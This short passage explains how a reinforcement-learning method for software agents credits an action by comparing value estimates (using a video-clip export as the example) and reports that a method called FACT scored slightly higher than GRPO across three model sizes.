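Here $V$ is the expected final score from a given state, and $Q$ is the expected score after choosing action $a_t$ but before seeing the result. Suppose the expected score is 60, choosing to export a clip raises it to 70, and the export then fails, which lowers it to 20. Training credits the choice with +10 and ignores the drop from 70 to 20, which is bad luck.

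A second model learns from these comparisons to predict how much credit each action deserves in ordinary attempts. On a five-point scale, FACT scored 0.05 to 0.23 points higher than GRPO across three model sizes. The method needs an environment that the software can restore exactly, which is possible for a saved video project but usually not for a live website.
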